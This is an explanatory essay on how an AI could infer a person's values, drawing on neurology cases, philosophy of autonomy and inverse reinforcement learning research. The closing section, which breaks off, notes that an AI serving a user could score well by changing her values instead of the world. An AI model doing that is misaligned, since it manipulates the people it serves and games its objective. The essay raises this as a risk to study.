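The commenter also worried that much of what makes a person unique lies in her distortions. If the AI removed them all, it might be left with the same perfect reasoner for everyone. Ku replied that she mostly does not believe in norms universal to all agents. She expects humans to share many criteria because they evolved together, with subtle differences due to development and surroundings. Even people with the same criterion could remain different if it took their current state into account. For instance, "Make your values more consistent while changing as little as possible" would lead a devout woman and an atheist to different values. Ku suspects that most people's criteria amount to something like this, a form of what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles and her particular judgements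 until they fit together, though her theory is officially neutral on this.

These answers rebut the charge that she has written her own idea of bias into the program, but they do not make it easier to tell bias from taste in a particular person. The man has probably never considered whether familiarity is a good reason to like music. If his criteria do not cover the question, his taste is a distortion on the strict reading but not on the permissive one.

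In 2021 another commenter raised the case of people whose social circle makes them want to freeze their moral views and reject further reflection. Ku replied that such status games are one more bias, which her method avoids by following only the paths on which people reason correctly from their fundamental norms. That works if the wish to freeze their views conflicts with something deeper, such as a wish to believe what is true. But if the devout Masha sincerely regards closing her mind as a religious duty, the wish is one of her higher-order criteria and was there when the simulation began, so by Ku's account it is not a distortion. Only another of Masha's criteria could overrule it, and if none did, the continuations in which she never reconsiders would fit her standards best.

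Ku has described her work as a scaffold in which someone who disagrees with one component could replace it with a different philosophical theory. The definition of distortion most needs replacing, because it uses a person's higher-order criteria to judge far more changes than most people have ever thought about.

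## Telling a legitimate change of values from damage or manipulation

Approaches other than Ku's method also require sorting legitimate changes in a person's values from damage or manipulation. If Masha's values lie in how she learns, an AI has to choose which experiences she learns from. If learning discovers values, the AI has to choose which reward signals to trust, and if values lie at the end of reflection, it has to choose which influences to let in. Only a strict time-slice view avoids the problem, because it ignores change. Some of the clearest cases come from medicine, because doctors have sometimes known the physical cause of a new desire and been able to remove that cause.

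### Three desires with a physical cause

Parkinson's disease kills brain cells that make dopamine, and many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine, to help them move. Some of these patients start to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively. HealthDay's *Impulse Control Disorders Common in Parkinson's Disease* reports that Daniel Weintraub and colleagues measured how often this happens in the DOMINION study of 3,090 patients in ordinary care. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* adds that the researchers, who had a manufacturer's support, chose patients at random during clinic visits in the United States and Canada and interviewed them about the four behaviours. They found at least one impulse control disorder in 17.1% of the patients on agonists and 6.9% of the others.

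If the two groups were otherwise alike, the drugs would explain about 60% of the cases among agonist users, since 6.9 is about 40% of 17.1. A man on an agonist who gambles away his savings might therefore have done so anyway. A single interview also can't establish whether the drug or the gambling came first. In *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed patients over time and found that about 46% developed a disorder within five years. The disorders were 4.2 times as common in patients who had ever taken an agonist, and more common with higher doses and longer treatment. They gradually went away after patients stopped the drug. These findings are strong evidence that agonists cause many of the disorders. An AI that relied on what patients say could easily miss the disorders, because few patients mention them unprompted,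 according to *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease*.

Mr. B. had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years when surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, for deep brain stimulation, which passes a current through them. Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014) report in *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* that his score on a standard symptom scale fell from 33 to 8 within six months. Around then he happened to hear Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio, and it moved him deeply. Music had never mattered much to him, and for decades he had preferred the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch songs. Now he bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs, played almost nothing else for years and never tired of them. But whenever the stimulator ran down, he ignored Cash and went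 back to his old favourites.

This evidence comes from one patient, and nobody tested him by switching the current off without his knowledge. Still, his old taste came back each time the current failed, which is hard to explain as an ordinary change of mind. Mantione and colleagues doubt that listening to Cash had become a new compulsion, because Mr. B. enjoyed it and felt no discomfort if someone stopped him.

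The third patient was a 40-year-old schoolteacher who made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter and talked about raping his landlady. His neurologists, Russell Swerdlow and Jeffrey Burns, found an egg-sized tumour pressing on his right frontal lobe. His behaviour returned to normal after surgeons removed it. The urges came back when the tumour regrew and disappeared again after a second operation.

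The tumour seems to have given him a new desire, but it may only have weakened his control over an old one. Burns thought this possible, according to CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior*. The man had denied any earlier sexual interest in children, though *The Neurobiology and Psychology of Pedophilia* also raises the possibility that he had one. Joyal (2023), in *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia*, reviewed 64 patients who began to behave sexually towards children after brain damage or disease. Most also did other impulsive things, such as stealing or propositioning strangers, and Joyal concludes that they had usually lost self-control in general rather than acquired a new sexual interest. The case reports recorded the earlier sexual interests of 26 patients, 21 of whom had shown no sign of being attracted to children. But people have strong reasons to hide such an attraction,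 so some of the 21 may have had it.

The three causes seem to act on different parts of the model described in the first section. Agonists act on the system that carries the prediction error, so they may distort what a patient learns to want. The gradual recovery fits this, since learned values take time to fade, although the body also takes time to adjust when a drug is withdrawn. Mr. B.'s liking for the Rolling Stones must have survived in his synapses during the years he preferred Johnny Cash. The current worked more like hunger, in that it was part of the situation he was responding to. The tumour probably affected the decision rule, which turns wants into actions. An AI with a perfect model of all three brains would know which part each cause affected, but it would still have to decide which wants to serve.

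### What the person thinks of the desire now

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 theory, summarised in *From Neuroscience to Law*, judges whether a person acts freely only by how her desires fit together at present. Philosophers call such theories structural. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke, and a second-order desire is a preference about first-order desires. A person acts freely when she wants to act on the desire that leads her to act. A smoker who longs to be rid of the craving but lights up anyway does not act freely.

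Frankfurt was writing about freedom and responsibility, but his theory also provides a test for changes of value. An AI would follow a new desire if the person wants to be moved by it and discount it otherwise. Suppose two men take the same agonist at the same dose and gamble equally heavily. One is ashamed and gives his bank card to his wife. The other says he has never felt so alive. By this test, the AI should help the first man stop but treat the second man's gambling as something he values. Frankfurt accepted a similar result for an addict who is glad to be addicted.

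This is reasonable if the second man knows what the drug does, has thought about it and still wants to gamble. It is less reasonable if the drug also produced his approval. Mr. B. felt so confident after his operation that he called himself "Mr. B. II", a new and improved version. He approved of his new self while the current was on, and Mantione and colleagues do not report asking him about it with the current off. If approval reward explains where higher-order preferences come from, friends can also change both what a person wants and whether he approves of wanting it.

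### How the desire arose

According to historical theories, whether a desire is a person's own also depends on how she came to have it. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman proposed that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that prevents her from reflecting, and she must be minimally rational and not deceiving herself. His later test is whether she would feel alienated from the desire now if she reflected on its history, so it depends on her present attitude rather than her attitude while the desire was forming.

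Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) uses the example of two philosophers, Ann and Beth, to argue that how a person came to hold their values matters. Ann works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is just as talented but values many other things more, for reasons she has carefully considered over the years. Their dean wants more books from Beth, so he has psychologists find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers secretly erase Beth's competing values and install Ann's. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy and, on reflection, completely endorses her new priorities.

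Beth now matches Ann in every respect relevant to a structural theory, so under such a theory their values must have the same status. Mele holds that only Ann's devotion is her own, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life, Beth did not arrange for this, and she cannot shed the values they gave her.

Frankfurt had already rejected this kind of argument in 1975, when he wrote that how a person came to identify with a desire doesn't affect whether they act on it freely. Nobody chooses the genes and parents that first shaped them. A defender of his view can agree that the dean did something terrible to Beth, but add that she now loves philosophy as sincerely as Ann does.

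Michael McKenna strengthened this reply in 2004 by imagining a woman whom a god creates instantly, as an exact copy of an ordinary adult. She has no history, but it seems she could act freely and care about things. Mele can accept this, because his theory rules out a certain kind of past but doesn't require a person to have any past at all. But then he has to explain why a bad past is worse than none. The obvious explanation is that Beth lost the values she had, while the created woman had no earlier values to lose. That loss explains how the dean wronged Beth, but it doesn't show that her new values are any less hers.

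Before the brainwashing, both sides agree that an AI should protect Beth, since she does not want the dean's treatment. The dispute matters more afterwards. On a structural theory, the AI should then help her write books. On Mele's theory, it has a reason to discount her new ambition, but restoring her old values against her will would bypass her judgement just as the dean did. Twenty years later, when she has students and friends who share her work, restoring the old Beth would destroy far more, even though her new values would have the same origin as on the first day. An AI therefore cannot use origin alone to decide when to undo a change.

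### Changes that a person steers

Nora Ammann applies the distinction between good and bad histories to AI. *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) first argues that values really do change. Someone may replace a value, as when a woman stops eating meat because she has come to care about animals. Someone who values courage may come to value compassion too. Someone who thinks honesty means not saying false things may refine that value to also forbid misleading people with true statements.

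Ammann counts a change as genuine only if it could have gone another way. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might decide that only a strong state can keep the peace. A supporter of the discovery view could say that one of these positions was already latent in the child. Ammann replies that this rules out a genuine change only if the child was bound to reach that position. She also points out that people meet situations they could not have represented before, so they can hardly have already had values about all of them.

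*The Value Change Problem*, which introduces her series of essays, concludes that AI must neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. She uses "legitimate" roughly as political philosophers do when discussing governments, to judge how something came about rather than whether the result is good. To keep the result the same, she imagines three people who all come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, and spends weeks listening to jazz until he understands what his friend hears in it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make members love it. Finley had no opinion about jazz until a recommendation system kept suggesting videos about it.

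Daniel's change is legitimate because he directed it and could have stopped, slowed or redirected it at any time. Elsa's is illegitimate because the cult took that ability away. Finley's is in between because the system weakened his control without removing it. On this account, legitimacy comes in degrees, as Ku's agential identity does. But it depends on the person's control over the process and does not require the change to satisfy that person's higher-order criteria.

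Daniel began with only a vague sense of what he would gain. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls such a pursuit aspiration and thinks it can be rational, even though the person cannot yet fully grasp the value she is working towards. L. A. Paul writes about transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which change people in ways they cannot foresee. Aspiration fits Ammann's account well. Parenthood is harder to fit, because a woman can choose to have a child but cannot try parenthood and then reverse her choice. If a change had to be reversible to be legitimate, becoming a parent, one of the most common and welcome changes in adult life, would be illegitimate.

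Judging a change of values only by the process that caused it is easier to accept when the result is repellent. Almost everyone discounts the schoolteacher's urges, partly because the urges themselves were repellent. If a tumour made a miser generous and he was delighted, many people would hesitate to call his generosity a symptom. A consistent procedural test would treat the two tumours alike. That is uncomfortable, but an AI that judged changes by their results could call any new value it disliked damage.

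### How a fixed description can block change

An AI can also interfere with values by preventing them from changing. Ammann explains this risk with C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which an explicit, simplified version of a value, often a number, replaces the richer value it was meant to represent. For example, a student goes to university to understand things, but once she receives grades, she focuses on whatever raises them. She notices less of what grades leave out, such as curiosity and wisdom, so she has fewer chances to discover that they were a poor measure of what she wanted.

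A firm that lets an AI sort its job applications runs the same risk. A manager reading the applications might come across an unusual candidate and realise that the firm had been looking for the wrong thing. If an AI scores everybody by the existing criteria, the manager loses that chance, and the better the AI applies those criteria, the fewer such surprises there will be.

Value extraction can cause the same problem, because it produces an explicit description of what someone values. Suppose an AI extracts Masha's values in June and then chooses her books, her holidays and the people she meets to suit them. In December it scans her again and finds little change. It could take this as proof that the June description was right, even though it had kept her away from anything that might have changed her. It could deliberately include things that don't fit the description, but it would then be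 choosing which new influences reach her.

Stating a value can be useful, and Ammann does not claim that it always impoverishes the value. Numbers make things easy to compare and combine, and someone who writes down her priorities may notice that two of them conflict. The risk of impoverishing a value is greatest when the description also controls what she sees next.

### Where the criteria disagree

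The table applies each criterion literally, though whoever proposed it might add exceptions. "Follow" means that an AI should treat the resulting desire as one of the person's values.

| Change | Frankfurt: does the person want to be moved by the desire? | Christman: would the person accept how it arose? | Mele: did it bypass the person's judgement and leave values they cannot shed? | Ammann: did the person steer it? |
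|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling on an agonist | Depends: some gamblers hate the urge and others welcome it. | Discount: most patients would object if they knew a drug was producing the urge. | Discount: the drug bypasses his judgement, and he took it only to move better. | Discount: he did not seek the urge, though he may be able to stop the drug. |
| Love of Johnny Cash | Follow: he is delighted with his new taste. | Follow: he connects it with the stimulator and does not seem to mind. | Unclear: the current bypassed his judgement, but switching it off removes the taste. | Unclear: he can end the change, but he did not seek or direct it. |
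| Urges caused by a tumour | Discount, if he wanted to resist them. | Discount: hardly anyone would accept a tumour as the source of such urges. | Discount: the tumour bypassed his judgement, and he could not shed the urges by himself. | Discount: he neither started the change nor controlled it. |
| Puberty | Follow: most teenagers come to accept their new desires. | Follow: few people would refuse to grow up. | Discount: hormones bypass judgement, and nobody can shed the results at will. | Discount: a child cannot choose, direct or stop it. |
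| Religious conversion after long study | Follow: the convert wants her faith to guide her. | Follow: she accepts the reading and discussion that led to it. | Follow: the change worked through her own judgement. | Follow: she sought it and could have stopped. |
| A strict upbringing | Follow: the devout girl wants to obey. | Unclear: she accepts it, but it may have taught her not to question it. | Unclear: a small child has little judgement to bypass. | Discount: she could not choose it or leave. |

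Puberty is the hardest case for Mele and Ammann. An AI that discounted every desire that began with hormones would discount most adult desires for love and sex. Mele could reply that a process bypasses someone's judgement only if she already has some, but an eleven-year-old has a good deal. Both could make an exception for normal development. But dementia is also common and unsought, so "normal" would have to mean something like "healthy", and the test would then depend partly on which results we think are good.

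Whether a religious conversion counts as a legitimate change of values depends on how it happens. A man who becomes a believer after a sudden vision did not seek or steer the change, which counts against its legitimacy under Ammann's criterion, although he may regard the suddenness as evidence that the vision came from God. If his doctor finds that he had a seizure at that moment, the result of Christman's test depends on whether he would still accept the experience as the source of his faith. Some believers would, because they think God can use a seizure.

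A strict upbringing matters most for Masha. If an AI discounts her early faith because she could not choose it, it should also discount her twin's secular outlook, which the twin did not choose either. No child chooses an upbringing, so lack of choice cannot separate good upbringings from bad ones. Christman's condition about reflection works better here, because it depends on whether the parents left the child able to question what they taught her. Masha eventually rejected the law, so her upbringing must have left her at least some of that ability. A woman who stayed devout might have had it too and never wanted to use it, so an AI cannot judge from her later beliefs alone whether her upbringing met the condition.

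### Whose standard to use

*On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Lukas Meier and Aaron D'Sa, 2025) considers patients whose choice of treatment depends on whether a brain stimulator is on. One imaginary patient, Ruth, has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. With the stimulator on, she moves better but feels low, and prefers a simple operation that would leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels able to face a harder operation that might remove the cancer. She is competent to decide in both states.

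Meier and D'Sa suggest asking such patients twice and compare five ways of handling a disagreement between the answers. Doctors could follow the latest choice, as a time-slice view recommends, or the earliest. They could follow the choice the patient makes in her usual state, much as an AI might average over many slices. They could show her in each state the reasons she gave in the other, in effect a short course of reflection. Or they could adjust the treatments on offer until she chooses the same one in both states, as an AI might act only where the end points of reflection agree.

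Meier and D'Sa expect that showing Ruth the reasons will give the most detailed picture, although it takes a lot of the doctors' time. But if she still disagrees with herself afterwards, she can't settle the matter from a neutral position, because the current is always either on or off.

The same difficulty affects every criterion that relies on the person's own opinion. If Beth judges her change after the brainwashing, she will approve of it, as will anyone who was manipulated thoroughly enough. If the earlier self judges, the devout Masha can veto her later loss of faith. An AI that always asked the present self would return to the time-slice view, and its answer would depend on when it asked.

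Ammann defends self-determination with arguments that do not depend on either the self before the change or the self after it. One, from John Stuart Mill, is that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should keep the freedom to change their minds. Another uses John Rawls's idea of choosing rules for a society without knowing one's place in it. Someone in that situation would want everyone to be free to develop new values, since she might be the one who needs to.

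The devout Masha could object that God's law is the one thing she cannot be wrong about. But she probably thinks that people raised in other religions, who are just as certain, should be free to leave them. So she has a reason to accept the rule, even though it might lead to a change she dreads. The arguments strongly support ruling out what the dean and the cult did, because both took away someone's ability to judge, secretly or by force. They help much less with Mr. B., with puberty, or with a novice who freely vows to obey her abbess in everything and so chooses to stop judging for herself.

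The law uses one standard that does not depend on what a person values. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a patient must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. Meier and D'Sa describe a man with Parkinson's disease who lost the ability to decide whenever his stimulator was on and had to live in a psychiatric hospital. With it off, he could decide but had crippling symptoms. His doctors asked him to choose while it was off, and he chose to have it switched back on and give up his ability to decide.

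His choice meets Mele's condition, because he arranged the change himself, but he gave up the power to correct course that Ammann's account requires. The doctors respected his choice by taking his values from a single time-slice, one in which he was able to weigh his options. They treated the decision as binding even after he could no longer confirm it. So a standard can be independent of a person's values and still let her decide what they are. But capacity can be used to decide between two of her states only if she lacks it in one of them. That doesn't help with Ruth, who has capacity with the stimulator on and off, or with Masha, who had it both as a devout woman and as an atheist.

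## What brain scans and behaviour can reveal about each target

To apply any of these criteria, an AI needs evidence about what a person wants and how she came to want it. The evidence it needs depends on where it thinks her values lie.

| Where her values lie | Evidence that would identify them |
|---|---|
| Her present decision policy | Her choices in many situations, or a brain model good enough to predict them |
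| Her learning process | Repeated measurements while she learns, with a record of her experiences and reward signals |
| A latent value | Her reward signals over a long period, and a way to tell which of them to trust |
| The end of her reflection | Evidence about her policy and learning rule, and a way to choose and simulate a course of reflection |

Behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect, and researchers have the most experience with it.

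### Beginners' errors read as preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain an agent's choices. The standard version assumes that, apart from random slips, the agent already knows how to get what it wants, which isn't true of a beginner.

Suppose a woman moves to a new town and cares only about getting to work quickly. The river path takes 20 minutes and the main road takes 30, but at first she doesn't know this. A common assumption is that the difference in reward between two options equals the natural logarithm of how many times more often she chooses one than the other.

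| Days observed | Road | Path | Inferred preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 8 | 2 | Road, by 1.39 |
| Last 30 | 3 | 27 | Path, by 2.20 |
| All 40 | 11 | 29 | Path, by 0.97 |

An AI that studied only her first ten days would send her by the slow route. If that route passes a bakery, the AI might also wrongly conclude that she likes bakeries and apply that conclusion in other towns. It could wait until she knows the routes, but people need longer than forty days to learn about careers or marriage.

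In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about someone's preferences while she is still learning them, as when a film service tracks the choices of a user who is finding out which genres she likes. They first assume only that her average shortfall from the best possible choice shrinks towards zero. They prove that an observer can then identify her favourite option but, in general, can't tell how she rates the others. Someone who always picks thrillers may hate every other genre or like them all just as much.

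They then assume that she chooses better options more often but not always, and that her estimates approach the true rewards. If she ends up watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, the gap in reward is about 0.69 between thrillers and comedies and 1.10 between comedies and documentaries. These gaps can be calculated because she sometimes picks the options she favours less. But the calculation requires knowing how strongly her choices respond to reward. If they respond twice as strongly, the gaps are half as big. Both models also assume a fixed reward function for her to discover, so they can't test whether her values are changing.

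An AI that only has to copy her policy needs less information. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts a 2004 result by Abbeel and Ng. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, an observer can imitate an expert by matching how much of each feature the expert's behaviour produces, but this doesn't reveal a unique set of weights.

### Inferring reward from someone's progress

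A beginner's mistakes can be useful evidence if the observer sees her correct them. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, imagine a French visitor, Bob, who watches his Japanese friend Alice learn a board game from her grandfather. Bob can't understand their explanation of the rules, but he sees which moves Alice gives up and which she keeps.

Jacq and colleagues assume that Alice's policy keeps improving in a particular way:

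π₂(a|s) ∝ exp(Q₁(s, a)/τ)

Here π₂ is her new policy, and Q₁ is the future reward, including a bonus for varied play, that she could expect from taking action a in situation s and then following her old policy. The number τ sets how random her choices are. If she now makes one move three times as often as another, their values under the old policy differ by τ ln 3. An observer who knows τ, both policies and how the game responds to each move can calculate a reward function that explains the change.

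In a simulated grid, one such improvement raised a learner's score from −19.7 to 0.72. An agent trained on the reward inferred from that single step scored 5.68, the maximum. When the observer saw only samples of behaviour, agents trained on the inferred reward outscored three of four kinds of learner on average and did slightly worse than the fourth.

The method recovers the reward only up to "shaping", which means adding amounts that cancel out over a whole plan. For example, we could credit the woman who packs to go to the sea with an extra 50 when she starts packing and deduct 50 when she leaves. If we ignore discounting, the same plan is still best, so we cannot tell from her progress whether the extra amounts belong in her reward function. An AI could use them harmlessly until, say, cancelled trains began sending her home to start again. It would then count each fresh start as a gain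 of 50. Jacq and colleagues warn that shaped rewards may fail in this way when the environment works differently.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that inverse reinforcement learning can also mistake means for ends, for example by treating a flu vaccine as rewarding in itself. He proposes that AI infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. For example, we can be confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, even though we have never seen him near one, because he presumably values his health. This method works well for things that matter because of their consequences. But an AI using it would not have predicted that Masha, who was devout, kept meat and dairy apart unless it already knew about her religion.

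People also sometimes get worse as they learn, which conflicts with the assumption of steady improvement. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume instead that a learner adjusts her policy in the direction that would raise her expected reward fastest, even if some steps make her worse. They also assume that her reward is a weighted sum of features the observer has listed in advance.

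Suppose a racing driver on a new circuit has a learning rate of 0.1. At first, braking a metre earlier would prevent two skids and cost one second, and she moves her braking point by 0.5 metres. Later, a further metre would prevent one skid and cost one second, and she moves it by 0.1 metres. If a skid costs her k and a second costs her c, then

0.1(2k − c) = 0.5 and 0.1(k − c) = 0.1

so k is 4 and c is 3. With real data, the observer has to estimate the learning rate and the driver's policy as well. (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) simplifies the problem by assuming a small, known learning rate.) In a simulated grid, Ramponi and colleagues recovered the weights of four kinds of learner, including some that did not follow their rule. In one of two simulated robot tasks, their method found a useful reward function where Jacq's did not.

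### Two unknowns

Those four learners were all algorithms designed to gain reward, but animals seem to learn less tidily. In *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making* (2020), Ashwood, Roy and colleagues analysed 78,000 choices by 13 mice. A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earned water by turning a wheel the correct way. The researchers described each mouse's policy by its sensitivity to the pattern and its bias towards one side, and divided every change in these into learning and noise.

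The standard REINFORCE rule, which strengthens choices that have just earned a reward, explained 30% of the changes on average. A version with separate learning rates and adjustments that let the mice learn from errors explained 92%. Under this version, the mice did not change in the direction that would raise their expected reward fastest. An observer who assumed they did could mistake a quirk of their learning for a preference. The percentages also depend on the model, and Ashwood and colleagues found in simulations that assuming the wrong learning rule leads to errors in separating learning from noise.

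Liu, Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks*, used a neural network to infer the learning rule instead of choosing a formula. Their best network predicted the choices of mice left out of its training data about 1% better than REINFORCE did, measured by log-likelihood, a small but statistically significant improvement. The inferred rule indicated that mice learned more after a run of rewards, and that their adjustments after errors tended to make them less accurate.

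Liu and colleagues caution that many learning rules can fit yes-or-no choices about equally well. They also pooled data from many mice because flexible networks need a lot of data. An AI looking for Masha's own learning rule could not replace her with an average of other people, and it would have only one loss of faith to learn from.

In both mouse studies, the experimenters could infer a learning rule because they knew what the reward was, while Jacq and Ramponi could infer a reward because they assumed a learning rule. For a person outside the laboratory, the AI has neither a known reward nor a known learning rule to start from. The mouse that hears a sound before its cheese illustrates the problem.

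| Meal | Value of the sound afterwards | Learning rate if the reward is 1 | Learning rate if the reward is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1/2 | 1/10 |

The sound's value rises identically in both cases, so if the mouse's behaviour depends only on that value, watching the mouse cannot tell us whether cheese is worth 1 or 2. Recording the prediction error would help, because the errors are 1, 0.5 and 0.25 with a reward of 1, but 2, 1.5 and 1.25 with a reward of 2. Even without knowing the scale of the recording, we could distinguish the two cases by checking whether the signal halved each time.

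Dopamine recordings may show how a brain learns, but Blanco-Pozo and colleagues found that a dopamine signal can look like a prediction error without affecting later choices. Researchers therefore have to manipulate a signal, as well as record it, to find out whether it drives the learning they are studying.

### Rewards that vary over time

Other methods allow the reward itself to change. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022), studied two groups of ten mice that each spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth. One group was thirsty and had a water port. The researchers modelled the reward at each place s as a sum of a few fixed "goal maps" uₖ, with weights wₖ that drift slowly:

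rₜ(s) = Σₖ wₖ(t)uₖ(s)

Researchers found one map centred on the water and another on the home port for the thirsty mice, and a map that rewarded exploring for the other group. In a simulation built from two maps, the method recovered both. But a model with three maps predicted unseen behaviour equally well, so predicting behaviour well doesn't show how many goals an animal has.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) models an animal as switching between modes, such as seeking water and going home. The switch can depend on where the animal is, and the reward can depend on where it has just been. This model described real animals' behaviour better than similar models without history. But if the reward can depend on history, a mouse that drinks and walks away may have switched to a new reward function, or it may have kept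 one that always assigns less reward to water after a drink. The same choice arose with Masha, whose hunger could be counted as part of her or as part of her situation.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that letting rewards vary creates new ambiguity at every step. One remedy it offers is to prefer the explanation with the fewest switches. Like Wentworth and Lorell's compression test, this treats values as unchanged unless the data justify a switch. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses an algorithm that updates its estimate in steps of constant size so that it can follow a reward that jumps, whereas shrinking steps would suit a fixed reward. In both cases, the designer decides before the AI observes a person how readily it will conclude that her values have changed.

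### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a piece of brain and the synapses between them. Researchers usually make one by cutting preserved tissue into very thin slices and photographing them with an electron microscope. They can do this only once to any brain, and the map omits anything held only in the brain's moment-to-moment activity.

A scan of a brain's wiring shows the strength of synapses only indirectly. In 2021 Holler and colleagues measured synapses in slices of mouse cortex and found that larger ones were stronger, so size is a useful guide. A synapse's effect also depends on its transmitter and receptors, and on neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin that change how whole circuits respond. Eve Marder and others have shown that a small circuit controlling a crab's stomach can produce different rhythms under different neuromodulators, even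 though its wiring stays the same. In 2023 Randi, Leifer and colleagues activated neurons one by one in the worm *C. elegans* and found that other neurons often responded differently from what the wiring predicted, partly because some signals travel outside synapses.

A plasticity rule is even harder to infer from a single map. A synapse may have reached a strength of 0.75 in two large steps or twenty small ones. To find the rule, researchers need to know what the neurons were doing and how their connections or responses changed afterwards. Lim, Brunel and colleagues did part of this in 2015 by comparing how neurons in monkeys' visual cortex responded to new and familiar pictures. They inferred that synapses weaken when the receiving neuron fires slowly and strengthen when it fires fast. In 2020, Nayebi and colleagues studied artificial networks, where the true rule is known, and showed that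 they could distinguish several types of rule using recordings from a few hundred units during learning. Liu and colleagues note that work on synapses often requires neural recordings or hand-designed formulas.

Brain mapping has advanced quickly. Researchers published the wiring of *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about half a billion synapses, together with recordings of some 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. Having both is more useful for value extraction than having the wiring alone, because it links structure to activity. But a whole mouse brain is roughly 500 times as large as that sample, and a human brain has about 600,000 times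 as many neurons as a fly's.

Brain emulation is still at an early stage. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues turned the wiring of a fly's brain into a simulation that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. They gave all the neurons the same simple electrical properties and kept the synapses fixed. The simulation models part of how a fly decides but not how it learns, so an AI could not use it to find out what a fly would come to want. Nobody has built a comparable simulation of a human brain.

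### A known algorithm with several possible goals

Armstrong argues that even if researchers overcame all these obstacles and knew exactly how a brain worked, they might still not know what it values. His example is a very simple agent with two buttons, red and green. It presses red until an outsider flips a switch, then green until the outsider flips it again, and so on. After many turns it shuts down. That is its whole algorithm, and at least three reward functions fit it. The last column applies each one to Masha.

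| What has value for the agent | What the switch does | The same account of Masha |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing red | Overrides its values, like forced brain surgery | She values the religious law, and her secular life overrides this |
| Pressing green | Frees it, like release from tiresome social obligations | She always valued a secular life, and her upbringing held her back |
| Pressing red or green, depending on the switch | Changes which button it enjoys | She used to value the law and now values a secular life |

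Armstrong generalises the problem by dividing any agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. A woman who makes a sandwich may want one and be good at getting what she wants, or she may want to avoid sandwiches and be perfectly bad at it. Both descriptions predict everything she does. Choosing the simpler description doesn't settle which is right, because Armstrong proves that reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the description's length. According to an introduction to his post, the proof covers one measure of simplicity and may not extend to every method that favours simple explanations.

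A commenter objected that ordinary knowledge rules out such absurdities. He said that when he picked up a kitchen knife, he made a sandwich and did not stab himself, so any theory that he wanted to be stabbed must be wrong. Armstrong agreed that a few assumptions about rationality rule out the most perverse accounts, but said that a great many others would remain. Armstrong wants to make value inference work, and thinks that spelling out enough assumptions will be long and complicated work.

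The commenter is right that we can dismiss the perverse accounts, which is why people usually understand each other well enough. But none of the three accounts of Masha is perverse. Masha, her friends and her parents could each sincerely believe a different one, and all would agree that she doesn't want to stab herself.

Another commenter argued that if pressing green lowered the agent's evolutionary fitness, the switch must have damaged it. But a woman who decides not to have children lowers her evolutionary fitness too, and we don't conclude that something has overridden her values. A better suggestion was that people, unlike the button-presser, can consider a description of their values and approve or reject it. This would help wherever Masha's answer stays the same. On religion, though, she would have given one answer at fifteen and another as an adult, and both answers are part of the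 behaviour the AI is trying to interpret.

A complete recording of Masha's brain since birth could show whether she changed her lunch order because of a new belief or a new desire, how quickly she learns from disappointment, and whether her habit of sorting meals began at home or at school. Better instruments would help answer these questions, but even the complete recording could not settle which of the three accounts the AI should accept, because all three are consistent with every event in it. To choose between them, the AI needs a definition of values, such as the one Ku tries to supply with her conditions for attributing preferences to a brain. Someone has to defend that definition with arguments, and a sharper scan would not strengthen those arguments.

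## What an AI would do if it could change the values it serves

An AI that scans Masha's brain to find out what she values, and then serves her, becomes part of the experience she learns from, because it chooses her news, suggests how to spend her evenings and answers her questions. It can then score well by changing the world to suit her values, or by changing her values so that the world already suits them. Whether it has a reason to change her depends on where its designers think her values lie.

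### Ten evenings

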